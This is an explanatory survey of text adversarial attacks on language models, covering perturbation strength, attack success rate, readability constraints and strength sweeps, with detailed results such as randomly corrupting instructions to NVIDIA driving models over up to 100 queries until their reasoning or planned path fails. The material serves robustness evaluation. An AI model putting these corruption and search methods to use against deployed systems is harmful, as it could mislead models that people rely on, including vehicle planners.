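# Perturbation strength in text adversarial attacks: attack success and the readability of corrupted inputs

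## Corrupted text, attack success and readability: the basic measures

A text adversarial attack changes the spelling or wording of an input so that a language model fails on it, while a person can still read it. The model may be a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, a translation system, or a general-purpose model that answers questions. Researchers call the change a perturbation and its size the perturbation strength. Developers attack their own models to learn how the models handle bad or hostile input, and each test requires a decision about how much change to allow. Stronger changes usually make the attack succeed more often and make the text harder to read. A model's failure on gibberish means little, because a person would fail too.

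Changing a single letter can change a classifier's prediction. Pluščec and Šnajder (2023) reprint an example of an attack called HotFlip in *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP*, a survey of ways to alter text for training models. A news classifier labeled a sentence about the hundredth birthday of the township of Soweto as world news with 57% confidence. After the attack changed "mood" to "moop", the classifier labeled the sentence as science and technology with 95% confidence.

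### Attacks, random noise and typing errors

*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes an adversarial example as an altered input on which the model fails in some prespecified way, although it handles the original as expected. The attacker searches for a change that causes this failure. Random noise involves no such search, since a program alters letters by chance and the tester records the model's average performance. Ordinary typing errors follow patterns, such as hitting a neighbouring key or writing "acheive" for "achieve", but nobody selects them to confuse the model.

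Attackers often imitate typing errors. Roth and colleagues list attacks that replace letters with their neighbours on a QWERTY keyboard, or words with common misspellings, so that a reader takes the result for careless writing. It may therefore be impossible to tell where a corrupted sentence came from without knowing how somebody chose it.

Some attacks delete each word in turn, measure how much the model's output changes, and then alter the most influential words first, which keeps the total change small. Others corrupt the text at random until something works. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) does this to NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models, which take in a view of the road and a short text instruction and produce a line of reasoning and a planned path. Its program randomly corrupts the instruction and queries the model, trying up to 100 fresh corruptions by default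 and stopping once the output is wrong enough. Each corruption is only random noise, but keeping the one that works turns the procedure into an attack. For example, an input that fails on one random corruption in twenty will fail at least once in 100 independent tries about 99% of the time. Researchers call the number of permitted tries the query budget, N.

### Operations on characters and words

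The usual measure of changes to letters is edit distance, or Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The table applies it to the common operations. The examples for deletion, insertion, substitution and swap, and the three word-level examples, come from Pluščec and Šnajder.

| Operation | Before | After | Edit distance |
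|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a letter | whale | whle | 1 |
| Insert a letter | whale | wyhale | 1 |
| Substitute a letter | whale | whalz | 1 |
| Swap neighbouring letters | whale | wahle | 2 |
| Change case | whale | wHaLe | 2 |
| Shuffle the inner letters | whale | wlahe | 2 |
| Replace a word with a synonym | a sad, superior human comedy | a lamentable, superior human comedy | 9 |
| Insert a word | The government made a quick decision | The government officials made a quick decision | 10 |
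| Delete a word | Her father wrote her a letter | Her father wrote a letter | 4 |

Swapping two letters counts as two edits because Levenshtein distance has no swap operation, although a typist makes the error in one slip. Changing a letter's case also counts as an edit if the program treats "h" and "H" as different characters. Replacing one word with a synonym can take more edits than a whole line of typos, so studies of word-level attacks normally count changed words instead.

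Developers also use the same operations to make models more robust, by adding lightly misspelled sentences to training data. Pluščec and Šnajder report that character noise at low rates mostly preserves a text's correct label. Word-level changes are riskier because replacing a single word can change a sentence's meaning.

### Attack success rate and accuracy under attack

The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate, or ASR. Let C be the set of test inputs that the model handles correctly before anyone changes them. Let S be those members of C for which at least one permitted perturbation, found within the query budget, produces the failure the attacker wanted. Then

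ASR = |S| / |C|

where the bars stand for the number of inputs in each set. If a model gets 800 test inputs right and the attack breaks 200 of them, the ASR is 25%.

Inputs that the model got wrong before the attack stay out of both sets. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that take sound, images and text together, explains that counting them would credit the attack with errors the model makes anyway. This rule gives each model its own denominator. *MissClick* (2026), which studies models that decide where to click on a screen, starts from 1,272 tasks and tests every attack on a given model using only the tasks that model solved correctly. Attacks on the same model are therefore compared on identical inputs, but the inputs may differ between models. A weak model that solves only the easy tasks will be attacked only on those.

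Accuracy under attack answers a different question. It is the share of all test inputs that the model still handles correctly once the attack has done its work, and the inputs that it got wrong at the outset count against it. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines the two measures next to each other, together with ordinary accuracy on unchanged inputs. When the attacker works only on inputs that the model got right, and success means a wrong answer, one formula connects them:

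accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)

Suppose model A gets 800 of 1,000 inputs right and the attack breaks 200 of those, while model B gets 900 right and the attack breaks 300. Both have 60% accuracy under attack, but the ASR is 25% for A and 33% for B. The models are equally good for a buyer who wants the most correct answers under attack, but a researcher studying how easily the attack overturns correct answers would consider B more fragile. *RobustBlack* (2024) points out that ASR equals one minus accuracy under attack only when the model's clean accuracy is 100%.

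Both figures depend on the attack as well as the model. A search can fail even when a harmful perturbation exists, so a measured ASR is a lower bound on the share of inputs that some permitted perturbation could break. A better search or a larger N can raise the measured ASR.

Some studies use a different denominator from the usual one, often for a good reason. Teymoorianfard and colleagues compute ASR over their full set of 195 driving scenes. Their data include no correct reasoning to compare with, so they use the model's output on the clean instruction as the reference and count an attack on the reasoning as successful when the new output differs from it by more than a threshold. This measures change, and some of the changes could in principle be improvements. They do have a ground truth for the planned path, and there they count an attack as successful only if the corruption adds more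 than one metre to the model's error on the clean text. They ask other researchers to state thresholds and query budgets, because a loose threshold can make the risk look larger than it is.

Attack software may also skip some inputs. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) lists skipped inputs separately, divides successes by attempted attacks, and also reports the average number of queries per attack. Unless the denominator is stated, a reader cannot tell whether a 40% success rate refers to the whole test set or only to the attempted inputs.

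### Three senses of readability

"Readable" can mean at least three things, and an attack may preserve one but not another. One example of an input is the harmless driving instruction "Please continue straight through the next junction before turning left."

Corrupted text is legible if a literate person can recover the original words from the altered letters. Nearly everyone can read "contnue" as "continue", for example. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (Seth, Stureborg and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition and adds that legibility depends on context, where in the word the changes fall, and what the reader already knows. Counting the changed letters is a poor substitute for asking people. A statistical model given only the number of replaced letters and the distance from the original agreed with the researchers' own judgements of legibility 56.7% of the time.

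Meaning preservation is whether the changed text still says what the original said. If an attack replaces "left" with "right" in a driving instruction, every word remains easy to read but the car goes the wrong way. People have to judge whether meaning is preserved, and the wording of the question matters. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, object to the common practice of asking how "similar" two sentences are, since people may call them similar when they differ by a few words but mean different things. They instead ask judges to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the changes preserve the meaning.

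Naturalness measures whether people take a text for ordinary human writing. "PLeaSe cOntiNue sTraIght" is legible and keeps its original meaning, but readers would assume that someone wrote it that way on purpose. To measure naturalness, Morris and colleagues mix real and altered sentences and ask judges to guess which are which. If the judges can't detect the alterations, they do no better than chance.

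How much each of these measures matters depends on the application. A car has to handle a garbled instruction whether or not the text looks suspicious. A plagiarist trying to fool a checker also needs the paper to read well to a teacher.

### The four constraints of Morris and colleagues

Morris and colleagues include readability in their definition of success. An attack starts from an input that the model predicts correctly and searches for a changed version that reaches the attacker's goal and satisfies every constraint. They sort the constraints found in earlier attacks into four kinds and illustrate each with a version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

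| Constraint | What it requires | A change that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The text keeps its meaning | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | The text stays close to the original, character by character | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | The text looks unmodified | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

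The last example is grammatical and keeps the meaning, but an attentive reader might suspect that someone had altered the line, because "gonna" first appears in writing in 1806, long after Shakespeare's death.

Semantics matches meaning preservation, and non-suspicion matches naturalness. Grammatical errors are one of the things that can reveal that a text was altered. Overlap limits the strength of the change and affects readers only indirectly. Legibility has no row of its own because Morris and colleagues treat it as part of semantics. In their view, a misspelled text keeps its meaning as long as human readers can correct the misspellings. For character-level attacks, much depends on that condition, which is a reason to measure legibility separately.

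Attacks that swap in synonyms, or that insert and remove words, are generally meant to satisfy all four constraints. Those that misspell words don't have to be grammatical, and those that paraphrase whole sentences don't have to overlap with the original text. A constraint can also fail to serve its purpose. Researchers usually require the meaning to stay the same so that the correct answer does too, but if the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning and changes the correct answer.

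The scheme also shows why attacks shouldn't be compared by success rate alone. One attack may beat another because it searches better or because its constraints are looser. When Morris and colleagues tightened the constraints of one well-known attack to match human judgement, its success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

### Units of perturbation strength

Edit distance is the simplest unit, and a program can compute it exactly from the two texts. Hamming distance is a related measure that allows only replacements. Many studies instead use a perturbation rate, the share of the text that changed. The word-level rate is the fraction of words with at least one change. The character-level rate is the number of changed characters divided by the total number of characters, and for small misspellings the numerator can be the edit distance.

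Other studies report the setting of the program that corrupted the text. Teymoorianfard and colleagues use a value σ (sigma) between 0 and 1 that controls how often each of several random operations is applied, and they run their attack at 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.7. A σ of 0.4 does not mean that 40% of the characters changed, because several operations with different effects act on the same text and their outcomes are random. Even a much simpler program that replaces each letter with probability 0.1 would change about six of the 61 letters in the driving instruction on average, and a single run could easily change three or ten. Finding the actual rate requires measuring it on the corrupted texts.

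Ordinal levels rank perturbations without measuring them. King, Ozen and colleagues (2025), in *PP3D*, test a browser tool that recognises scam pages from a screenshot and the text in it, and they define five levels for the text:

1. typo-like noise in the characters
2. light paraphrase or synonyms that keep the overall meaning
3. misleading insertions or reordering that partly alter the meaning
4. antonyms, reversed sentiment or false claims that invert the meaning
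5. heavy distortion of both characters and sense, which obscures or breaks the meaning

The order of the levels is intuitive, but they differ in the kind of edit as well as the amount. Changing "left" to "right" belongs at level 4 and takes four character edits, fewer than several level-1 typos might need. King and colleagues had a language model write the altered text from a description of each level, so the levels have no fixed number of edits. A drop in performance between levels 3 and 4 could come from more change or from a different kind of change, and the levels alone are not enough to tell which.

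Embedding similarity is meant to measure how close two texts are in meaning. A trained model called a sentence encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction. Many attacks reject any change that pushes the value below a chosen threshold. Changing more of the text does not always lower the similarity. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks on detectors of machine-written text and reports both the perturbation rate and the similarity for each. The paper's own attack changed more of the text than an older one called PWWS (7.26% against 4.71%) but had a marginally higher similarity (0.9506 against 0.9488). Similarly, HQA changed more of the text than ABP (23.57% against 14.63%) but had a higher similarity (0.8854 against 0.8709). HQA did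 far more damage on a separate readability score, with a change of 72.16 against 26.40 for ABP.

The measure is known to handle opposites poorly. Encoders learn from the contexts in which words appear, and Roth and colleagues note that common word embeddings place "east" close to "west" and "fast" close to "slow". A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that an instruction still sends the driver the same way. They consider people to still be the best judges of meaning.

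Terminology also varies between papers. Li and colleagues use "attack strength" to mean the maximum number of queries the attacker may make during training, not how much of any one text changes.

### Fixed and proportional strength

A tester can cap the changes at a fixed number or at a share of the text. Seth and colleagues cite an attack that allows only one or two changed characters per input, which is a small change in a long text but a large one in a very short text. Two edits change 0.3% of a 700-character paragraph and 2.9% of the driving instruction, which has 70 characters with its spaces. In "Turn left", which has nine characters, two edits change 22% of the text and may well fall on the only word that matters.

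A proportional cap of 10% would allow 70 edits in the paragraph, seven in the instruction and, after rounding, one or none in "Turn left". The damage per line stays roughly even, but a longer text has more places where an edit can land, so the attacker has more chances to hit something the model depends on. Teymoorianfard and colleagues tried instructions of 12, 29 and 51 tokens (the words and word pieces a model reads). Five altered tokens would be 42% of the shortest and 10% of the longest. By contrast, with a probability setting such as σ, the expected number of changes rises with the length.

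When test inputs vary in length, a fixed cap allows harsh attacks on short inputs but only mild ones on long inputs. The overall ASR averages the two, so it depends on the proportion of short inputs in the test set.

Seth and colleagues replace a chosen fraction of the letters in each word, rounding the number of letters down. At a fraction of 0.3, three letters change in a ten-letter word but none change in "the", because 0.3 times three is 0.9, which rounds down to zero. Three-letter words stay intact until the fraction reaches a third.

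### One instruction at three strengths

The driving instruction has ten words and 70 characters (61 letters and nine spaces), not counting the full stop. The table shows it under light, moderate and heavy corruption. The character rate is the edit distance divided by 70.

| Strength | Text | Edit distance | Word rate | Character rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Please continue straight through the next junction before turning left | 0 | 0% | 0% |
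| Light | Please contnue straight through the next junctiom before turning left | 2 | 20% | 2.9% |
| Moderate | Pleese contnue straght througgh thw nexxt junctiom befpre turnimg lefy | 10 | 100% | 14.3% |
| Heavy | Pkeqde vomyinye dtrqkgyt yhrkuvh tye mezt kumcyiom vedorw tyrminv lwft | 28 | 100% | 40% |

The light version drops one letter and replaces another. The moderate version makes one edit in every word, which gives the maximum word rate of 100% but a character rate of only one seventh. In general, one edit per word gives a character rate of one divided by the average word length, counting the space. The heavy version replaces 28 letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. Its word rate is also 100%, though most readers could probably work out the moderate line and few could make sense of the heavy one without having seen the original. Once a character-level attack has changed every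 word, the word rate is of little use on its own.

Edit distance can also misrepresent how much a change affects legibility or meaning. Capitalizing the whole instruction gives an edit distance of 60, more than twice that of the heavy version, and a character rate of 86%, with no loss of legibility. Changing "left" to "right" makes the instruction wrong, but the edit distance is only 4, with a word rate of 10% and a character rate of 5.7%.

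The choice of denominator matters less, though counting only letters, without spaces, raises the moderate version's figure from 14% to 16%. Reporting a percentage without its unit causes more confusion. For this sentence, "10% perturbation" could mean one altered word, or seven altered characters, each in a different word.

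## How attack success rises with perturbation strength

A success rate measured at only one strength doesn't show whether half as much corruption would have been as effective. To find out, a tester can run a strength sweep, which repeats the same attack at several strengths and holds everything else fixed: the inputs, the model, the kinds of edit, the query budget and the definition of failure. If one of these changes along with the strength, the tester can't tell which change affected the success rate.

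### The ReasonBreak sweep

Teymoorianfard and colleagues ran a sweep on Alpamayo1, one of the two NVIDIA driving models in their study. They kept the default budget of 100 tries for each of their 195 scenes and corrupted only the text instruction, not the images of the road. In this part of the study, the model only responded to recorded scenes and did not drive. The researchers compared its reasoning and predicted path with a reference.

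A separate language model splits each passage of reasoning into four parts: the object that matters, its relation to the car, the implied risk and the planned action. It then scores how far each part has moved from the reasoning on the clean instruction. For a plan to slow down to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, the parts are that vehicle, the distance to it, the risk of a collision and the slowing down. The reasoning also counts as a failure if it has at least twice as many tokens as on the clean instruction, which is called a slowdown, or if it is missing entirely. The predicted path counts as a failure if its error grows by more than one metre.

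The table gives the attack success rate at each strength, in percent.

| σ | Path | Object | Relation | Implied risk | Planned action | Overall reasoning | Slowdown | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24.8 | 66.4 | 81.4 | 65.6 | 69.0 | 68.7 | 13.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 30.9 | 76.4 | 88.9 | 78.1 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 20.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.4 | 33.6 | 76.5 | 88.9 | 85.0 | 83.2 | 83.6 | 24.8 | 4.7 |
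| 0.7 | 39.2 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 88.2 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 31.7 | 6.9 |

No column falls at any step. The rarest failures grow most in proportion. Between σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.7, the rate for missing reasoning rises about sixfold and the slowdown rate more than doubles, while the path rate grows by 58% and the failure rate for overall reasoning by only 26%. This is partly because the overall reasoning rate starts at 68.7% and so cannot double. In percentage points, overall reasoning and slowdown rise equally, by 18 points each. The share of scenes in which the overall reasoning holds up falls by more than half, from 31.3% to 13.3%.

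Some columns level off in the middle of the sweep. Between σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.4, the object rate rises only from 76.4% to 76.5%, and the relation rate does not change. Both then rise again, by 8.6 and 6.4 points respectively, so a tester who had stopped at 0.4 could easily have reported that the attack had reached its limit. The sweep starts at σ = 0.1 and has no row for clean text, so readers cannot tell how many of these failures would occur without any corruption.

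A high attack success rate does not necessarily mean more dangerous driving. In the scenes where the attack changed the overall reasoning at σ = 0.4, the predicted paths led to collisions 0.85 percentage points less often than with clean text. Where the attack on the path succeeded, the collision rate rose 5.8 points to 15.6%. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found only a weak correlation between changes in the reasoning and changes in the path. The path column is therefore the better guide to physical risk, although its numbers are less than half as large.

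### Sampling error with 195 scenes

Another 195 scenes would have produced somewhat different rates. The usual estimate of this uncertainty is the standard error,

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the success rate and n is the number of scenes. For the path at σ = 0.1, this is √(0.248 × 0.752 / 195), or about 0.031. The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, which here means six percentage points either way. For the difference between two rates, the standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. This gives the following rises, in percentage points, with their 95% margins:

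| Change in σ | Rise for the path | Rise for overall reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.25 | 6.1 ± 8.9 | 8.5 ± 8.8 |
| 0.25 to 0.4 | 2.7 ± 9.3 | 6.4 ± 7.9 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 5.6 ± 9.5 | 3.1 ± 7.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | 14.4 ± 9.1 | 18.0 ± 8.1 |

The rise from 0.1 to 0.7 is larger than its margin in all eight columns of the sweep. Only five of the 24 single steps exceed their margins, all of them in the object, relation and implied-risk columns. So the data support the claim that more corruption breaks more scenes, but they aren't enough to tell whether σ = 0.4 is worse for the path than σ = 0.25. By the same calculation, reducing the margin on a path step to five points would take about 680 scenes.

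The success rates are averages over resampled sets of tries, so 24.8% of the 195 scenes is not a whole number. Resampling reduces the effect of chance in which corruptions the program drew, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having a small number of scenes.

The calculation also treats the scenes at each strength as a fresh sample, although the sweep uses the same 195 throughout. This usually makes the margins too wide. From σ = 0.1 to σ = 0.25, the attack on the path gained about 12 scenes on balance. A standard test for paired results divides this net gain by the square root of the number of scenes that changed in either direction. If the attack broke 12 new scenes and lost none, the result is 12/√12, or 3.5, which is above the cutoff of 1.96. If it broke 30 new scenes but lost 18 it had broken at σ = 0.1, the result is 12/√48, or 1.7, and chance could explain the gain.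 Scene-by-scene results are needed to tell which happened.

Attack success also varies with the wording of the instruction. Teymoorianfard and colleagues repeated the attack starting from ten other instructions, written with malicious intent, which the model mostly did not follow when the text was clean. With the default corruption, the path rate ranged from 34.4% to 38.4% across the ten. This four-point spread, at constant strength, is larger than the change in path rate between σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.4.

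A tester can design the test to remove some of this noise. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie et al., 2026) makes a light and a heavy version of each of 4,200 French test questions by dropping apostrophes, dropping accents or adding keyboard typos. The heavy version keeps every edit of the light one and adds more, so a question can't come out worse at the lower level just because chance put the light edits in a more damaging place. The paper compares each altered question with its original and reports the share of words that actually changed (10.14% for a target of 10% with keyboard typos). To estimate uncertainty, it resamples whole groups of questions that share a source, because those questions are not independent. An attack with random tries could achieve something similar by reusing the same random numbers at every strength.

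### What σ controls

σ controls how often three random operations apply: changing capitals, scrambling the letters within words, and adding noise to characters. Teymoorianfard and colleagues do not report the rate of each operation at a given σ, but they cite *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), which does. Its settings change capitalization and letter order far more than they change the letters themselves.

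*How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT* (2017) uses some types of noise that change which letters a word contains and others that change their order. Replacing a character keeps the order but substitutes random information for some of the original, while swapping and scrambling change the order without adding anything random. For example, a scrambler that keeps the first and last letters of "straight" in place can arrange the other six in 720 ways, all with the same eight letters.

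Since σ is not a perturbation rate, the slope of its curve is hard to interpret. For each 0.1 increase in σ, the path rate rises by 4.1 points in the first step and by 1.8 and 1.9 points in the next two. The model may grow less sensitive as corruption increases, or increases in σ may alter the instructions less at the upper end. Measuring the edit distance of the corrupted instructions at each setting would help distinguish the two explanations.

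Values of σ are not comparable to corruption rates from other studies, even when the numbers match. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) uses corruption rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 for MulTypo, a program that inserts, deletes, substitutes and transposes characters. The driving sweep includes the same three numbers as values of σ.

### Text length and the success threshold

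Instruction length affected the driving results more than σ did. Teymoorianfard and colleagues repeated the attack with instructions of three lengths. The models' default length is 29 tokens. The rates are again in percent.

| Tokens | Path | Overall reasoning | Slowdown | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15.4 | 51.0 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| 29 | 33.6 | 83.6 | 24.8 | 4.7 |
| 51 | 53.0 | 90.5 | 22.7 | 7.3 |

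The path rate rises by 37.6 points from the shortest instruction to the longest, compared with 14.4 points over the whole range of σ. The path figures fit a model in which every token adds the same independent chance that the attack succeeds. With 12 tokens, the attack fails in 84.6% of scenes. With 29 tokens, it should fail in 0.846 to the power 29/12, or 66.8%, and succeed in 33.2%. The measured success rate is 33.6%. For 51 tokens, the model predicts 50.9%, and the measured rate is 53.0%. Three lengths are too few to establish the model, and the slowdown rate doesn't follow it. The longer instructions also contain different words, so length may not be the only cause. Even so, two sweeps at the same σ are hard to compare if their texts differ much in length.

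The definition of failure can matter just as much. In a second experiment, the Alpamayo models drove through 50 clips in a simulator, where each predicted path moves the car and so changes what the model sees next. The program corrupted the instruction afresh at every step and queried the model once, without searching for a corruption that worked. Teymoorianfard and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the car strayed further from the true path than it did with clean text, by more than a threshold, for at least four consecutive steps. They then varied the threshold:

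| Extra deviation required | Alpamayo1 | Alpamayo1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 72% | 48% |
| 1.0 m | 58% | 34% |
| 1.5 m | 50% | 30% |
| 2.0 m | 44% | 26% |
| 3.0 m | 32% | 20% |

For Alpamayo1, the number of successful attacks falls from 36 clips to 16 as the threshold rises. A deviation of half a metre could put a car over a lane marking, or it could pass unnoticed on a wide street. The comparison between the models depends less on the choice of threshold, since Alpamayo1 does worse at every one. The required duration makes little difference, as Alpamayo1's rate was 76% when a single step was enough and 68% when the deviation had to last 11 steps.

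The simulator's 72% for Alpamayo1 is more than twice the 33.6% from the recorded scenes, even though the simulated attack used no search. The thresholds differ (half a metre and one metre), and small errors can build up over time in the simulator, so neither figure can be added to the other's strength curve.

### Curves that rise, flatten and jump

Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, measure strength in a unit that is easier to interpret, the number of altered words. They estimate which words most influence a Polish text classifier, then alter the top one, the top two and so on up to ten. In each of these words, their program changes at least one character and at most 15% of the word or four characters, whichever is smaller. Each input gets one altered version, with no repeated tries.

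Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, replace Latin letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а". They attack a classifier, built on the language model RoBERTa, that labels text as human-written or machine-written. An attack succeeds when the classifier labels a machine-written text as human-written.

*Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) adds typos to school mathematics problems one at a time. In each round, the program finds the most influential words, tries a batch of typos in them, and keeps the one that pushes the model furthest towards saying that it can't answer. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same problem set, GSM8K, but places typos at random, changing one letter in each selected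 word.

| Study | Target | Strength | Result at each strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | Polish RoBERTa classifiers, keyboard errors | 1, 2, 4, 8, 10 words | Success rate: 5.3%, 9.6%, 14.9%, 22.5%, 24.9% |
| Creanga and Dinu | RoBERTa classifier, look-alike letters | 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% of characters | Success rate: 13%, 32%, 40%, 41%, 41% |
| Gan and colleagues | Mistral-7B, chosen typos | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 typos | Accuracy: 43.7%, 38.6%, 35.4%, 27.1%, 19.2% |
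| Zhu and colleagues | Average of four open models, random keyboard errors | 0%, 5%, 10%, 30% of words | Accuracy: 68.6%, 61.9%, 55.7%, 19.1% |

The Polish curve rises throughout but slows down. The first altered word adds 5.3 points and the tenth adds 1.1. The slowdown is more likely to come from differences between texts than from the attack changing the most important words first, because it also appears when the attack ranks words by a simple gradient method that did little better than random choice. That curve runs from 2.9% to 13.5%, and in both cases the first word accounts for about a fifth of the final rate. If some texts are easier to break, they fail early, and each further edit has only the harder ones left to break.

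That curve is an average over very different tasks. Attacks using keyboard errors succeeded against the RoBERTa classifiers 21% of the time on legal clauses and 2% of the time on a cyberbullying detection test, averaged over all numbers of altered words and all ways of choosing them. Success also depends on the kind of edit. Dropping accents in the ten most important words succeeded on only 3.7% of inputs, fewer than a keyboard error in a single word.

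Creanga and Dinu found that attack success more than doubles between 5% and 10% of characters replaced, then barely changes after 15%. The average number of replacements kept growing, from 60 per text at the 20% level to 89 at the 30% level, so the plateau did not come from running out of letters to replace. At every strength, the classifier's average score (where 1 means certainly machine-written) nearly equals the share of texts it still labels correctly, from 0.868 and 87% at the lowest strength to 0.584 and 59% at the highest. The plateau may be due to almost every text scoring close to 0 or close to 1, which would explain this match. An attack would then either reverse a text's score completely or leave it almost unchanged, and about six in ten texts would keep their correct label however many letters changed. A tester who tried only 5% and 10%, or only 20% and 30%, would have misjudged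 the effect of strength by seeing only the rise or only the plateau.

Jumps in attack success are harder to identify because they depend on which perturbation levels the tester chooses. In the data from Gan and colleagues, the model Gemma-7B loses 1.2 points of accuracy on the mathematics problems with the first typo and 1.9 with the second. Its accuracy then falls seven points, from 36.8% to 29.8%, between two and four typos. The number of typos doubles at each level, so later steps should produce larger drops, but the loss per typo also rises to 3.5 points before falling to 1.7 between four and eight typos. Mistral-7B shows no such jump, and its largest loss per typo comes with the first one.

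Comparing chosen typos with random ones shows how much of an attack's success comes from its search for damaging edits. Four random typos lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 43.7% to 39.2%, while four chosen by the search lowered it to 27.1%. Gemma-7B scored slightly higher with four random typos than with none (40.3% against 39.9%). These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and their absolute scores are mostly of historical interest, but results for random typos still can't be used to estimate an attack's success at the same edit distance.

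### Random typing errors in recent models

Zhu and colleagues report the steepest of the recent curves. They tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, using 1,000 examples per task and three random seeds. On the mathematics problems, keyboard errors in 30% of words cut average accuracy from 68.6% to 19.1%. If no problem went from wrong to right, this corresponds to an attack success rate of about 72%, from random errors and a single try. The decline sped up after the first 10% of words. Accuracy fell by 6.7 points over the first 5%, by 6.2 over the next 5%, and by an average of nine points per 5% from there to 30%. Swapping neighbouring letters did more damage, lowering accuracy by 13.7 points at the 5% level and to 11.2% at 30%.

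Accuracy fell less on other tasks, and least on yes-or-no questions about a passage. This is partly because a model can get about half of those questions right by guessing, but can almost never guess the answer to a mathematics problem. Accuracy on tasks with few options therefore levels off early, so a flat stretch of the curve near the guessing rate is not evidence of robustness.

Some edits barely lower accuracy even when they are frequent. When Zhu and colleagues inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know", accuracy stayed near the clean level at every rate. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, made five kinds of typing error in 35,030 Korean exam questions, at five levels from 5% to 25% of the syllables. Four kinds disturb the letters inside a syllable, and accuracy fell steadily as these became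 more frequent, by up to ten points. The fifth, deleting spaces, left accuracy close to the clean baseline even at the highest level. With this many questions, the 95% margin of error on a single accuracy figure is about half a point, so Lee and Lee could detect differences too small to show up in a test of 195 scenes.

The French test by Yu and colleagues, which covered six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, produced much smaller losses. The heavy versions, with up to about 10% of words altered, lowered accuracy by 0.63 to 1.79 percentage points, averaged over the three kinds of edit. The loss was statistically significant for only two of the six models. At the same rate of altered words, keyboard errors lowered accuracy on mathematics by 12.9 points in the test by Zhu and colleagues, at least seven times as much. The tests differ in ways that help explain this gap. Yu and colleagues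 protect numbers, along with the target words in questions about word meaning, while damage to numbers dominated the mathematics failures that Zhu and colleagues examined. The French questions also come with a list of possible answers, and some of the edits only drop an apostrophe.

Accuracy can also miss early damage. Yu and colleagues use the Brier score, which measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the right answer, with lower values being better. For Qwen3-32B, light edits changed accuracy by only 0.17 points, which was within chance, but significantly worsened the Brier score, from 0.276 to 0.283. In one arithmetic question, Qwen3-14B kept the right answer under light edits and switched to a wrong one after a single further edit, but the probability it gave to the right answer had already changed before the switch. A sweep across perturbation strengths that records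 probabilities can show this drift before the success rate changes.

There is less evidence on the strongest commercial models. Zhu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at only one modest strength, with errors in 10% of words, so their results don't show how its accuracy changes as strength rises. Keyboard errors lowered its average accuracy over the four tasks from 90.8% to 81.5%. With extended reasoning switched on, accuracy fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%.

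Small tests sometimes show accuracy rising as perturbations get stronger. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) puts a typo in every fourth, third or second word of legal exam questions. All three models it tested did worse overall with typos, but not all of them got steadily worse as typos became denser. The paper calls for larger samples and more runs. *LANTERN* (2026) reports that accuracy falls as a program duplicates more letters, though two small models, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, gained slightly under some of the noise it tested. A tester who sees such a gain should repeat the run with new random edits before looking for an explanation in the model.

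## Why small corruptions can be enough

At σ = 0.1, the lightest setting in the driving tests, the attack still changed the overall reasoning in more than two thirds of scenes. A result like this can have at least four causes. A misspelling can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. The edits can fall on the few words that determine the answer. The attacker may have many tries and need only one to work. The model's output may also vary from run to run on unaltered text. The last two can produce a high attack success rate even against a model that handles nearly every individual corruption correctly, so a tester needs to know how much each cause contributes.

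### How a misspelling changes the tokens

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, so it doesn't receive the letters themselves. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from very small units, such as single characters, and joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of merges. Developers derive this list from how often the pieces occur together in a large body of text. Common words usually end up as one token and rare words as several.

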